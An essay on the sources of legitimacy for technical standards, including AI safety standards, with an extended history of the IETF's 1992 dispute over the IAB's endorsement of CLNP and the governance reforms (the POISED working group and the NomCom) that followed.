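# Where technical legitimacy comes from when AI safety standards are set

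## What makes a technical standard legitimate?

A technical standard is a written specification or method that a group has agreed on and expects others to follow, either by choice or because a law refers to it. Standards set the size of A4 paper, the shape of wall sockets and the format in which computers exchange data. Many come from standards bodies, which draft and approve them under published procedures. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In recent years, organisations have begun to write safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI), covering, for example, how to test a model before release or how a company should manage the risks of its systems. Most of the people who write these standards were not elected, and most of the people they affect never saw a draft. Legitimacy is the standing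 that gives people reason to accept a decision they did not make and may dislike. Engineers, officials and companies disagree about where that standing comes from when the decision is technical.

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document that is established by consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and gives rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use" (the definition is published on the website of HZN, the Croatian standards body). A note to the definition adds that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, and should aim at the best outcome for the community. An older definition, from ISO (1976), required the consensus or general approval "of all interests affected by it". The current definition has only the word "consensus", which under the ISO/IEC procedural rules requires a committee to resolve substantial objections. A committee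 can therefore reach consensus without hearing from people who never knew it existed.

### How a voluntary document becomes binding

ISO cannot fine anyone, and a company breaks no law by ignoring an ISO standard. But many companies would struggle to stay in business if they ignored the standards that matter in their trade.

Sometimes market pressure makes a standard binding in practice. Once enough sockets share a shape, firms have to make plugs that fit it or lose sales. This can happen without a committee, when one firm's own design spreads until everybody uses it (a de facto standard). Contracts are a more deliberate way to bind suppliers. A hospital buying infusion pumps can write a standard's number into the purchase terms, and a supplier who then departs from the standard is in breach. Buyers who cannot inspect a product themselves often ask for a certificate instead. One standard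 with such certificates is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, private firms rather than ISO audit companies and issue the certificates, and in Britain a national accreditation service vets those firms. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business AWS all hold such certificates for parts of their AI operations.

A law can also give a standard legal effect by citing it. In the United States, a federal agency can incorporate a standard by reference in its regulations, which gives a text published by someone else the force of law. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one requested by the European Commission, is legally presumed to comply with the law that the standard supports.

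So a document that its drafters called voluntary can reach people who had no say in it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, noted that self-governing associations have little power of their own. They depend on voluntary compliance, or they act "in the shadow of the state" and rely on its laws and enforcement. Standards bodies fit that description. The content of a standard also affects firms' costs. If a draft sets a limit that one firm's product already meets and a rival's does not, the rival pays for a redesign. Firms therefore have good reason to send staff to the drafting meetings, and the committees need them there because the firms have much of the knowledge. This can lead to capture, in which the parties that the rules ought to bind control the rule-making process.

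### Belief, right, power and expertise

Legitimacy has two senses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense, which concerns what people believe about an authority, from a normative sense, which concerns whether the authority meets some benchmark of acceptability. The sociologist Max Weber used the descriptive sense. He held that a system of authority is legitimate when the people under it have a certain faith in it, and that this faith matters because it produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit does. For example, a manufacturer who thinks a committee had the right to set a safety limit is less likely to look for a way around it in a bad year than one who follows it only because the certificate helps sales.

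A survey of engineers could measure whether they believe a standards committee is legitimate, but not whether the committee deserves that belief. People sometimes trust bodies that a single vendor runs, and sometimes ignore bodies that do careful work. Philosophers distinguish a de facto authority, which people generally obey, from a legitimate authority, which has a right to their obedience. The political theorist David Beetham takes a position between the two. He holds that a power relationship is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", which means people can judge that their own institutions fall short. This account suits engineering communities because engineers tend to have firm views about how technical decisions should be made. In 1992 the engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the Internet's core protocols, rejected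 a protocol direction that their own leadership had set.

A firm can have the power to set a standard even if it has no right to do so and nobody believes it does. If one firm makes nine of every ten phones, its charging connector will become the standard, and accessory makers will adopt it because they would otherwise go bankrupt.

Expertise is harder to distinguish from legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to do something. The entry includes an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. A client would do better by following a financial adviser's sound instructions than by choosing investments unaided, but the adviser has no standing to demand compliance, and a client who ignores the instructions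 does not have to answer to the adviser. Similarly, test engineers can be right about what a limit should be without having the right to impose it.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates several possible groupings of countries for writing standards on advanced AI, scoring legitimacy and expertise separately. The governments that signed the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety, score high on expertise and low on legitimacy, presumably because the group leaves out most of the world.

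### Four sources of standing

People who defend a standard usually appeal to one of four things: a mandate (a law or an office gave this body the job), expertise (these people know the subject), a fair process (those concerned could take part and got an answer) or good results (the standard works). The ISO and IEC definition of a standard covers all four by referring to a recognised body, science and experience, consensus, and benefit to the community, but it has no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

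In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber named three grounds on which people accept domination: tradition, the charisma of a leader, and legality. Legality includes both valid statutes and functional "competence" under rational rules, so a qualified official has both a mandate and expertise. Most standards bodies are formally set up this way. In practice, tradition and charisma can help too, as when a committee has existed for a century or an engineer who invented much of the technology speaks up. But Weber was explaining why people obey, which doesn't settle whether they should.

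Scharpf used Lincoln's phrases to explain why people in a democracy have a duty to obey. Government "by the people" has input legitimacy because its decisions come from people's own preferences. Government "for the people" has output legitimacy because its decisions solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot, and serve the common interest rather than that of office holders and their clients. A captured committee can fail to serve the common interest even if its standard is technically sound. Scharpf thought consensus gives strong input legitimacy, since someone who has consented can hardly complain, though its output legitimacy is weaker because the search for agreement may block any effective solution where interests conflict. A majority vote breaks the deadlock, but he thought it needs a group with a shared identity, in which the majority gives some weight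 to the losers' welfare.

Scharpf was writing about states, which have a defined set of citizens, whereas a standards committee is made up of whoever takes part. Its decisions also affect outsiders, much as, in Scharpf's example, the German central bank's interest rates could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for them.

Another political scientist, Vivien Schmidt, thought that input and output legitimacy left out what happens in between. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, or more plainly process legitimacy, which depends on whether decision-making is efficient, accountable and transparent, and whether it gives organised groups a hearing. The ISO/IEC (2019) guidance for standards bodies has nearly the same headings, including transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus. Schmidt conceded that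 the categories overlap, since a group that presses its case during drafting might count under input or process. A committee with a good process can still write a bad standard, and Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, called throughput legitimacy indispensable but no substitute for the other two.

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. His answer is called the service conception. A directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the people it addresses, and it binds them if they are likely to act better on those reasons by treating it as binding than by working things out for themselves. A binding directive replaces their own weighing of the reasons, whereas advice would only add another reason to weigh.

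A charger maker already has reason to prevent its products from causing fires. If it has no laboratory, adopting a competent committee's limit will serve that reason better than guessing. On Raz's account, authority is therefore piecemeal, and a rival with a better laboratory than the committee's may have no duty to defer to the same limit. The need to coordinate with others can still give the rival reason to defer. Raz considered coordination a major factor, perhaps the main one, in the legitimacy of political authorities. Many standards exist almost entirely for coordination, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where nobody has a better-informed private opinion.

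Critics have found Raz's account too thin. Some say that it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of a case because of a rule. Raz replied that people do best to override a rule only in clear cases. In Darwall's example, a financial adviser seems to pass Raz's test but still lacks authority. Raz could reply that the advice is conditional, because nobody is obliged to pursue wealth. That reply is less useful in matters of safety, which the maker is obliged to care about, so an expert on fires looks more like an authority than an expert on shares does. Nathan Adams would also require an authority to be trustworthy and to accept the responsibility that comes with issuing directives. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objected that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people. This objection has some force for standards too, because an engineer who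 has lost an argument in an open meeting may implement the result while still thinking it wrong.

### The charger that overheats

Suppose chargers for electric bicycles are causing fires, and a country wants a rule setting the battery temperature at which a charger must cut the current.

Suppose a ministry has the legal power to set a temperature limit for charging batteries, and an official proposes 45 °C, copied from an old rule for phones. A group of battery chemists, whom nobody appointed, has tested 2,000 cells and recommends 55 °C, which leaves a margin below the temperature at which cells start to fail. The national standards body runs a committee that anyone may attend, publishes drafts, and replies in writing to every objection. After a year the committee agrees on 60 °C, but thirty of its forty regular members work for charger makers whose current models run at 58 °C.

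Now suppose that the country could try out each limit for a year and count the fires.

| Limit | Who proposes it | What speaks for it | Fires per million chargers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | Ministry | Mandate | 11.2 |
| 50 °C | Nobody | Results | 5 |
| 55 °C | Chemists | Expertise | 8 |
| 60 °C | Committee | Process | 12 |

The ministry's strict limit does badly because it makes chargers so slow that a fifth of riders buy illegal imports. Chargers that obey the limit cause only 4 fires per million, but the imports cause 40, so the average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2. The chemists' limit does worse than their tests predicted because riders charge in hallways, under coats, where the sensor reads low.

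Good results are the most persuasive source of legitimacy, but they aren't known when the decision is due, so people have to judge by the other three sources in the meantime. The committee can claim the consent of everyone who attended, but the tenants who sleep above those hallways did not attend. They were allowed to, but a tenant would have had to take the day off, while the makers could send salaried staff. That looks like capture, though the makers may also have been the only people present who could have predicted the trade in imports. The result of Raz's test also depends on whose outcomes are counted. A maker that considers only its own product should obey the ministry, whose limit gives it the safest charger, but across the whole country the ministry's limit is nearly as bad as the committee's.

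### Top-down and practitioner-driven legitimacy

The ministry's number has top-down legitimacy, which is standing that comes from an office, a mandate or a law. The committee's has practitioner-driven legitimacy, which comes from the agreement of the people who build and operate the technology. Both the ministry and the committee also draw on other sources. An elected parliament passed the ministry's law, the ministry can hire chemists, and voters will blame the minister for the fires. The committee relies on its members' knowledge and its procedure, and will point to chargers that work, but it also sits inside a standards body that the state recognises. Its number is voluntary until a law or a large buyer cites it. The same people can work on both sides. James Gealy of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, edits an ISO/IEC document on testing language models and co-edits the European standard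 on AI risk management, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*.

Four kinds of organisation now write AI safety standards or the material that goes into them: formal standards bodies, government institutes, independent evaluators and the AI companies themselves. Formal standards bodies work through committees. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC published a first AI standard in July 2026. A month earlier, the American national standards organisation, ANSI, published *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which invited contributors to a standard for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own association, publicly backed that project. Government institutes test models and develop methods. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British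 AI Security Institute offers to work out practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to mandate requirements. Independent evaluators are outside organisations that examine the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for them as a way to avoid relying solely on governments for technical skill or leaving companies "grading their own homework". The companies write their own safety frameworks, which *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares with international risk management standards. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed reports that the body would set standards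 for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reported plan does not include the federal oversight that the companies had first wanted.

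## What happened when the Internet's leaders chose a protocol in 1992?

In 1992 the Internet's technical standards came from the IETF. It had begun in January 1986 as a forum for contractors to the US Defense Department's research agency and had since opened to anyone who wanted to take part. Engineers wrote the standards in working groups, mostly by email, and met three times a year. Directors for each technical area, such as routing or security, supervised the working groups and together formed the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). According to the IETF's *Proceedings of the Twenty-Fourth Internet Engineering Task Force* (1992), the IETF was the standards arm of a more senior body, the IAB. The IESG sent its recommendations to the IAB, which made the final decision on what became a standard. The IAB approved nine standards actions in June 1992, according to the Internet Monthly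 Report (1992).

### Two shortages and a quick fix

Every packet of data on the Internet carries the address of the computer that should receive it. In IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol (IP) then in use, an address is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. The world had far fewer computers than that in 1991, but registries handed out addresses in blocks of three fixed sizes. The smallest block had room for 254 computers. The middle size had room for 65,534, but only 16,384 blocks of that size existed. A university with 300 computers was too big for the smallest block, so it took the middle size and left more than 99% of it unused.

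Routers, the machines that pass packets along, were also running out of room in their tables. A router looks up each destination in its table, and because network numbers followed no order, the tables at the core of the Internet needed a line for every network in the world. Saving addresses made these tables longer. Giving the university two small blocks, for example, would free some 65,000 addresses but add a line to every core table. The IAB wrote in *IP Version 7* (1992) that by July of that year tables had already overflowed in places, and some networks could no longer reach all the others.

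The IAB held a workshop on the Internet's future architecture in July 1991. That November, partly on the IAB's initiative, a group named ROAD (for routing and addressing) began looking for solutions. It proposed a short-term fix, classless inter-domain routing (CIDR), which abolishes the three fixed sizes. Under CIDR, a registry can give the university 512 addresses that take up one line in the tables. If a network provider serves 128 such universities from one unbroken range of addresses, routers elsewhere need only one line for all of them. But CIDR addresses still had 32 bits, so they would run out eventually, and ROAD could not agree on what should come next.

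ROAD was also a closed group. Steve Deering (1992), an engineer at Xerox, wrote that he got in only because he had discovered it by accident and asked what was going on. In a 2026 exchange, veterans of the period still differed about it. Craig Partridge, who had sat on the first IESG, recalled mixed reviews and thought the IETF had never tried a closed group again. Brian Carpenter (2026), in *ROAD*, answered that the group had worked, because it identified the problems and the IESG then got people working on them.

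The IESG took over the long-term question. It recommended that engineers start on CIDR at once and spend about six months comparing proposals for a new protocol, so that the IETF could choose at its meeting in November 1992. It sent this plan to the IAB for consideration.

### A protocol from the rival family

One candidate for the new protocol came from a competing project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of computer network standards that committees under ISO had been writing since the late 1970s. The historian Andrew Russell wrote in *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013) that if everything had gone to plan, the Internet as we know it would never have sprung up. Governments backed OSI. The US Commerce Department supported a directive that government computer purchases include OSI, and many American companies preferred it to the Internet's own protocols (TCP/IP).

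The Internet Hall of Fame (2015), a programme of the Internet Society, blamed OSI's collapse on its cumbersome committees and credited the Internet's success to open design and constant testing of prototype code. This account comes from the winning side, but it matches what many IETF engineers believed in 1992. They thought of OSI as a set of documents and their own work as running software. The two camps overlapped, though. The IESG had an area for OSI integration with two directors, and several IETF working groups were trying to make OSI software run on the Internet.

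OSI's counterpart to IP was the Connectionless Network Protocol (CLNP). The IAB regarded CLNP as little more than a revision of IP to fit the OSI framework. Its addresses could be up to 20 bytes (160 bits) long. Ross Callon, an engineer at the computer maker DEC, had proposed running the Internet's existing software on top of CLNP, in a scheme called TUBA ("TCP and UDP with Bigger Addresses"). Users would keep their email and file transfer programs, and only the format of the underlying packets would change.

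### The meeting in Kobe

In June 1992 the Internet Society, a new non-profit organisation, held a conference in Kobe, Japan. On 15 June its trustees brought the IAB into the Society and renamed it the Internet Architecture Board. The IAB met in Kobe on 18 and 19 June to consider the IESG's plan.

The IAB agreed about CIDR and rejected the rest. Its chair, Lyman Chapin, announced the outcome on 1 July in *IAB's proposals in response to the work of the ROAD group* (1992). Chapin wrote that the danger to the Internet was "real and immediate", so the IAB could not accept another six months of analysis. The IAB said the IETF should start planning for a new version of IP based on CLNP, which it called IP version 7 because experimental protocols had already taken the numbers 5 and 6.

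The IAB gave its reasons in a longer draft. CLNP already had a specification and several working implementations, so nobody would have to design a protocol from scratch. CLNP also left more room in each packet for optional extras. The IAB expected the OSI and Internet protocols to merge eventually and thought CLNP would help. It admitted some weaknesses, such as data fields that newer processors handled awkwardly, and listed unfinished work, including error reporting and multicast (sending one stream of packets to many receivers at once). It argued that a few more months would only encourage people to spend their time "crafting arguments" for and against CLNP.

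This was a serious case. James Van Bokkelen (1992), an executive at the software vendor FTP Software, expected vendors to take three or four years to respond to any new protocol, and did not think all applications would have changed over before the turn of the century. On that schedule, six months mattered. The weak point was the deadline, because nobody knew how long CIDR would delay it. The IAB called projections of address use "difficult and highly arguable" and predicted only that the space might run out "in the foreseeable future".

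The IETF normally let many proposals compete until experience showed which was best. This time, Chapin wrote, the Internet might "drown in its own explosive success" before that process finished. The IAB had therefore endorsed a single option, and Chapin acknowledged that this unavoidably offended Internet traditions.

### The protest on the mailing lists

The first serious attack came a day later from Craig Partridge, an engineer at BBN, where Chapin worked. In *IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake* (1992), he objected to both the protocol and who would control it. Deering replied within three hours and added a complaint about how the IAB had reached its choice.

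On the technical side, Partridge argued that CLNP solved only the shortage of addresses and was a step backwards in other respects. Commercial products already supported IP multicast, while CLNP had only proposals for adding it. Engineers were beginning to send sound and video over the Internet, but as far as Partridge knew, nobody had tried to send voice over CLNP. Deering thought that the IAB was replacing addresses that were too short with addresses that were too long. A basic IPv4 packet starts with 20 bytes of control information. Dave Piscitello (1992), who defended the IAB's choice, put the CLNP equivalent at 15 bytes before addresses, so two full-length addresses would bring it to at least 55. Deering wrote that if all anyone wanted was longer addresses, it would be far better to make minimal changes to IPv4, and that if the Internet had to go through a big upheaval, it should get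 more out of it than longer addresses.

Running code, the IETF's usual evidence, did not settle this argument. CLNP had more running code than the rival proposals, some of which were only months old. Van Bokkelen noted that a fairly large share of the Internet's routers could carry CLNP already or after an easy upgrade. But IPv4 had working multicast software, while CLNP had only plans for it.

The objection about control was that ISO owned CLNP. If the Internet adopted it, Partridge expected that any change the engineers wanted to make to their most basic protocol would also need ISO's approval. The two communities disagreed about whether to test a protocol before standardising it and whether to charge for copies of the text. Partridge recalled that the Internet community had decided a few years earlier not to join up with ANSI and ISO because the processes seemed incompatible. According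 to Bob Braden's minutes of an IAB meeting in June 1990, Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's inventors, suggested a joint group with an ANSI committee, and someone asked whether ANSI approval of the core protocols would benefit anyone. Partridge said the IETF had since tried twice to harmonise a protocol with ISO, and that both attempts were unpleasant and one wasted some years of effort.

The IAB had anticipated this objection. It insisted in its draft that "change control" over the new protocol must stay with the IAB and the IETF, but it also promised a specification compatible with CLNP. Noel Chiappa, a director of the IESG's Internet area, pointed out that if the IETF changed CLNP in any useful way, its version would no longer work with ISO's, and that compatibility was the best reason to choose CLNP. Van Bokkelen, speaking as a vendor, argued similarly that a modified CLNP would lose the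 benefit of the existing software and take about as much effort to build as lengthening the addresses in IP.

Piscitello, a director of the IESG's OSI area, thought the IETF could have both. CLNP packets can carry optional fields, and computers ignore certain kinds of option that they do not recognise. If ISO set aside some option numbers for the IETF, each side could add features without breaking the other's equipment. Piscitello also repeated Chapin's point that the same CLNP specialists attended the IETF, ANSI and ISO meetings. That made cooperation more plausible, but it did little to reassure engineers who did not go to ISO. Brian Lloyd (1992), a consultant who had liked the CLNP idea, became less enthusiastic after Partridge argued that the promise of compatibility made IPv7 "CLNP by another name". Lloyd did not want to adopt ISO's way of assigning addresses along with it.

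Deering's complaint about procedure would have applied whichever protocol the IAB had chosen. He called the process "undemocratic and closed" and objected to "a decision handed down from a closed IAB meeting", which rested on the work of the closed ROAD group. New proposals had appeared or improved since ROAD last met, and CIDR had left time to compare them openly. Deering thought the IESG's six-month plan had been sensible. The IAB had a mandate and unquestioned expertise, so his objection was to the legitimacy of its process.

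### Decision or advice?

The IAB's members were taken aback. Steve Crocker (1994) recorded in *The Process for Organization of Internet Standards Working Group (POISED)* that many people understood the IAB's message as a decision, or as a sign of the decisions it would make later, but many if not all IAB members had meant it as advice and thought they were opening up the discussion. Crocker directed the IESG's security area and chaired the working group that examined the affair afterwards. He wrote the account in January 1993 and tried to make it neutral.

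The IAB's own words support reading its choice of CLNP as either a proposal or a decision. Chapin wrote of "proposals" and looked forward to "a lively discussion" at the next IETF meeting. But he also wrote that the step offended Internet traditions, which advice alone would hardly do, and the IAB's draft called the choice a "proposal" in one sentence and a "decision" in the next. Supporters also read it as a decision. On the mailing list of RIPE, a group of European network operators, Juha Heinanen called it "a sound one" and backed it. When no one else replied publicly, Daniel Karrenberg, who also liked the proposal, asked whether he could take the silence as RIPE's support. He then asked people to write to him privately so that he could count them.

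The IAB's role in the standards process mattered more than its wording. Any working group that kept developing a rival protocol would eventually need approval from the IAB, which had just announced the protocol it favoured. That made the IAB's advice hard to ignore, whatever the board intended.

Steve Crocker's brother Dave remembers the episode more harshly. In *OSI*, a thread on an Internet history mailing list, Dave Crocker (2013) wrote that there had been "a vigorous and even healthy debate" before Kobe and that the IAB cut it short. In a later message, Crocker (2013) called the IAB's move a "preemptive termination" of a consensus effort that was making progress. He had a stake in the dispute, since in 1992 he sat on the IESG, whose plan the IAB had overruled, and had written a rival proposal, IP Address Encapsulation (IPAE), with Bob Hinden. But he also said that CLNP had been holding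 up quite well on technical merit, even though it competed with his own proposal.

Records from the time support part of this. The Internet Monthly Report for June 1992 lists a new IPAE draft and a revised overview of PIP, another candidate, so work on alternatives was under way when the IAB met. It is much less clear how close anyone was to agreement, since ROAD had failed to settle the same question a few months earlier.

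Tony Li, who co-wrote the CIDR specification, disagreed with Dave Crocker in the same thread. Li remembered the IAB as an old boys' network, and said engineers respected its members even when they disagreed with them. He recalled that the members had been trying to lead and build consensus at the same time. They "misstepped", Li wrote, and "the community overreacted". Crocker replied that only personal respect for the members had saved the IAB from abolition. In a 2004 thread, *How the IPnG effort was started*, Christian Huitema, who sat on the IAB in 1992, described the CLNP proposal as largely a continuation of earlier debates about addresses.

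John Day (2013), a veteran of the OSI work, agreed with Crocker that the IAB had ended the debate too early. He argued that the IETF had reached consensus easily in its early years because its members were so alike, and that every consensus process gets messier as participation widens. He also claimed that after Kobe the IETF set the rules of the contest so that the answer had to be "anything but CLNP". Crocker did not defend the later rules; he said only that they had not existed before Kobe. If Day is right about them, the IAB did lasting damage to CLNP, the protocol it was trying to help.

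Steve Crocker put part of the blame on growth. When the Internet community was small, the IAB's members were in close touch with the technical groups' daily work. By 1992 the IESG and its area directorates stood in between, and a working group was "two or three layers" away from the IAB. An engineer who disliked the IAB's message might never have spoken to anyone who wrote it, and the IAB had less chance to learn that what its members meant as a helpful push would look like an order. But the layers cannot be the whole explanation. Phill Gross, who chaired the IETF and the IESG, was also a member of the IAB, and the IAB had the IESG's plan in writing when it chose to override it.

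### Kings, presidents and voting

The IETF met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 13 to 17 July with a record 687 people, 28% more than at its previous meeting in March. The IAB gave way on the first day. It dropped its position and accepted the IESG's plan to start on CIDR and choose the new protocol in November, according to *Boston IETF report* (1992), a trip report for RIPE. CLNP stayed in the running. Callon's proposal had its own session in Cambridge, and so did PIP and IPAE. On 23 September a message on RIPE's mailing list still described the content of IPv7 as "a matter of heated debate". (The IETF later chose a different design, IPv6.)

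By then the argument had moved on to who should decide. On the Thursday afternoon David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT and former IAB member, gave a talk called *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992). Clark described the tradeoffs a growing community faces in managing change: an open process lets everyone be heard but a closed one makes progress, and a quick process keeps up with reality but a slow one leaves time to think. Clark rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favor of "rough consensus and running code", which became the IETF's motto.

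Clark's next slides listed things the IETF did badly, including setting long-term direction and "growing our processes to match our size". Clark compared the IAB's part in approving standards to the House of Lords and asked whether the IESG could do the job alone, but thought that some checks and balances were good. An earlier slide gave addressing as one example of the difficulty of "assigning the correct degree of fear to distant elephants". So Clark shared some of the IAB's worries, and admitted alongside the famous line that the IETF did not yet have a good way to act on them.

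That evening the IETF held an open plenary session, with a large debate about the relations between the IAB, the IETF and the Internet Society. Steve Crocker called it "extraordinarily contentious".

The motto suited the engineers' habits. Steve Crocker wrote that the IETF had no formal members and no tradition of voting, and that it generally decided by consensus, with leaders mediating when necessary. But Russell, in *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), treated the motto as an expression of political as well as technical values, and later questioned how well those values fitted the Internet's past. The chapter on this history in Russell's book *Open Standards and the Digital Age* opens with Clark's slide and is titled *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014). Andrew Sullivan summarised Russell's argument in a 2026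 discussion, *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, saying that the network's early designers had to satisfy a single customer, the US Defense Department, whereas the OSI committees used older forms of governance that were in an important sense more open. On this view, the IAB in Kobe acted much as the Internet's leaders always had, and the engineers who objected were asking for a kind of consensus that earlier standards committees had practised. A review of the book found it ironic that the crowd cheered Clark's line with so little sense of this history.

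Russell's account explains why the IAB's members were so surprised. A small group of respected designers had steered the Internet for years, so successfully that the network was outgrowing its addresses. By July 1992, however, hundreds of people who had never worked under those designers were writing the standards and building the equipment. On 12 August Cerf, as president of the Internet Society, asked the IETF to form a working group on how to appoint the IAB's members and how to settle disagreements among the IAB, the IESG and the IETF.

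## How did the IETF change who decides?

The working group that Cerf had asked for formed in August 1992 as POISED (Process for Organization of Internet Standards), with Steve Crocker as chair. Its charter covered appointments to the IAB, disagreements between the boards and the IETF, and how to ensure that everyone with an interest in a standard had a fair chance to be heard. All three issues came out of the Kobe affair. The engineers had not chosen the people who overruled the IESG, the procedures did not make clear what the IESG could do about it, and few people had known that a decision was coming.

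At the time, appointments in the IETF were made from the top down, and the engineers who wrote the standards chose nobody at any level. The Defense Department's research agency had appointed the original IAB, which then chose its own new members. The IAB appointed the IETF's chair, and the chair chose the area directors who made up the IESG. Nobody had a fixed term. In June 1992 the Internet Society's trustees had gained the power to appoint the IAB. Three founding organisations had named the first three trustees, and those three had picked the rest.

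Anyone could join POISED, and most of its work happened by email. Steve Crocker put the traffic at 20 megabytes, or thousands of pages of plain text, and wrote that much of it was fragmented or stuck on narrow issues. The demand that stood out was for a clear process for choosing leaders, with an explicit role for the community.

### A plan to abolish both boards

After several weeks, Crocker and the technology writer Carl Malamud tried to focus the argument by proposing, in *Possible Changes in the Standards Development Process* (1992), to replace the IAB and the IESG altogether.

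They thought the anger over Kobe came largely from surprise. They also blamed delay, since drafts went through several layers of review and it was often unclear what the IAB's review added to the IESG's. And they blamed a lack of accountability, because leaders had no fixed terms and answered to nobody below them.

Their plan gave technical decisions and oversight of procedure to separate boards. A Technical Board, serving two years and made up mostly of the people who ran the areas, would approve standards. A five-member Process Board, serving three years, would hear complaints and rule only on whether the Technical Board had followed its published rules. If the Technical Board had handed a question to a closed group, as the IAB did with ROAD, the Process Board might have insisted on an open working group. Fifty signatures would be enough to force a hearing on whether a claimed consensus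 existed.

Crocker and Malamud thought that small, closed design teams were useful and would form anyway, so they did not want to ban them. As a safeguard, they wanted an open working group to hear every team's proposal and judge it against written criteria. Some criteria already existed as custom, such as the requirement that a routing protocol have three independent implementations that worked together. With written rules, a working group could reject a politically convenient proposal that had no code behind it, and cite the reason.

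### Three days in Washington

The IETF met in Washington in mid-November. On the Tuesday afternoon, Chapin (still the IAB chair), Phill Gross and other IAB members offered to keep both boards but have the IESG handle every step in approving a standard, including the final decision. That gave the reformers most of what they wanted from a new Technical Board, and Crocker wrote that it made the radical proposal unnecessary.

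The IETF next considered who would choose its leaders. Most people wanted the community's consensus behind the choice. An election was the obvious way to get it, but that required a list of voters, and the IETF had no members. Crocker considered this one of the IETF's strengths, and a list of voters would have created a membership.

Crocker and Malamud had already considered the possible lists of voters. One suggestion gave a vote to people who had attended some number of recent meetings, and another to people whom a board of peers had certified as competent. Attendance favoured those with travel budgets, and the mix of attendees changed with the host city. An organisation could also send a large group to one meeting, or wait for a meeting near its offices. Crocker and Malamud also wanted to be able to show a court that the IETF was not a cartel formed to exclude outsiders.

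The IETF's usual method did not suit choosing people either. A working group reaches rough consensus by changing a draft until the objections are dealt with, and Crocker and Malamud pointed out that objections to a person are very hard to deal with in that way.

The solution was a nominating committee, now known as the NomCom, with seven members drawn by lot from volunteers. The only qualification was to have attended two IETF meetings. The Internet Society would supply a non-voting chair, and the IAB and IESG would each send a non-voting observer. A lottery still needs a rule about who may enter, but a mistake in that rule does less harm than a mistake in a list of voters. A group with 51% of the votes in an election can win every seat, while a group with 51% of the names in a lottery gets about half of the committee on average.

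The rest of the scheme limited the power of the committee and the people it chose. Members of both boards would serve two-year terms, with half of each board starting in odd years and half in even years, so that no single committee could replace a whole board. The IAB would ratify the choices for the IESG, and the Internet Society would ratify those for the IAB. If the committee could not agree on one name, it could send several and let the ratifying body pick. Leaders could also be removed mid-term. An ombudsman would try to settle the complaint, and if that failed, a second committee drawn at random could dismiss the person by a two-thirds vote.

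The organisers put this together on Wednesday and Thursday and presented it at the open session on Thursday evening, which ended with a clear decision to go ahead. Within a couple of weeks the IAB had cleared its queue of standards and the IESG was approving standards on its own. The Internet Society's trustees gave general approval on 10 December, in a session that was broadcast live over the Internet. Their main worry was whether the Society would be legally liable for the IESG's decisions.

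### A mild revolution

Dave Crocker (2003), in *The Kobe "revolution"*, called the change "impressively mild". He counted only three changes. Final approval moved down one level in the existing hierarchy, from the IAB to the IESG. Area directors and IAB members, who used to stay until they tired of the job, now faced review every two years. And the IETF created the NomCom to do the reviews. Crocker thought the restraint was deliberate. The reformers treated the IETF's own way of working as a kind of running code and changed only what they had to.

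The IETF kept the same two boards, the IAB and the IESG, and some of the same members, but changed who appointed them. In June 1992, trustees appointed the IAB, which appointed a chair, who appointed the area directors. From 1993, a small, randomly chosen group of ordinary participants picked the members of both boards, and the bodies above them could only approve or refuse the choices. Ratification still gave the IESG a mandate from above, but its members now owed their seats to people who took part in the work.

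Crocker was writing to problem-statement, a mailing list the IETF had set up to identify its own faults. Others on the list had often cited 1992. Its final report, which Elwyn Davies edited and the IETF published in 2004, said that the management structure no longer matched the IETF's size and complexity, that the IESG had too much work, and that too few people held too much of the influence. Approval had moved to the IESG in 1992 as a remedy for delay, but by 2003 the IESG had become one cause of delay.

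The IETF separated running the organisation from writing standards, but it did not move approval of standards down to a lower body again. In 2018 it gained its own company, the IETF Administration LLC, which handles contracts, money and legal compliance and has no say over what a standard contains. The NomCom picks three of the company's directors.

### How the lottery works now

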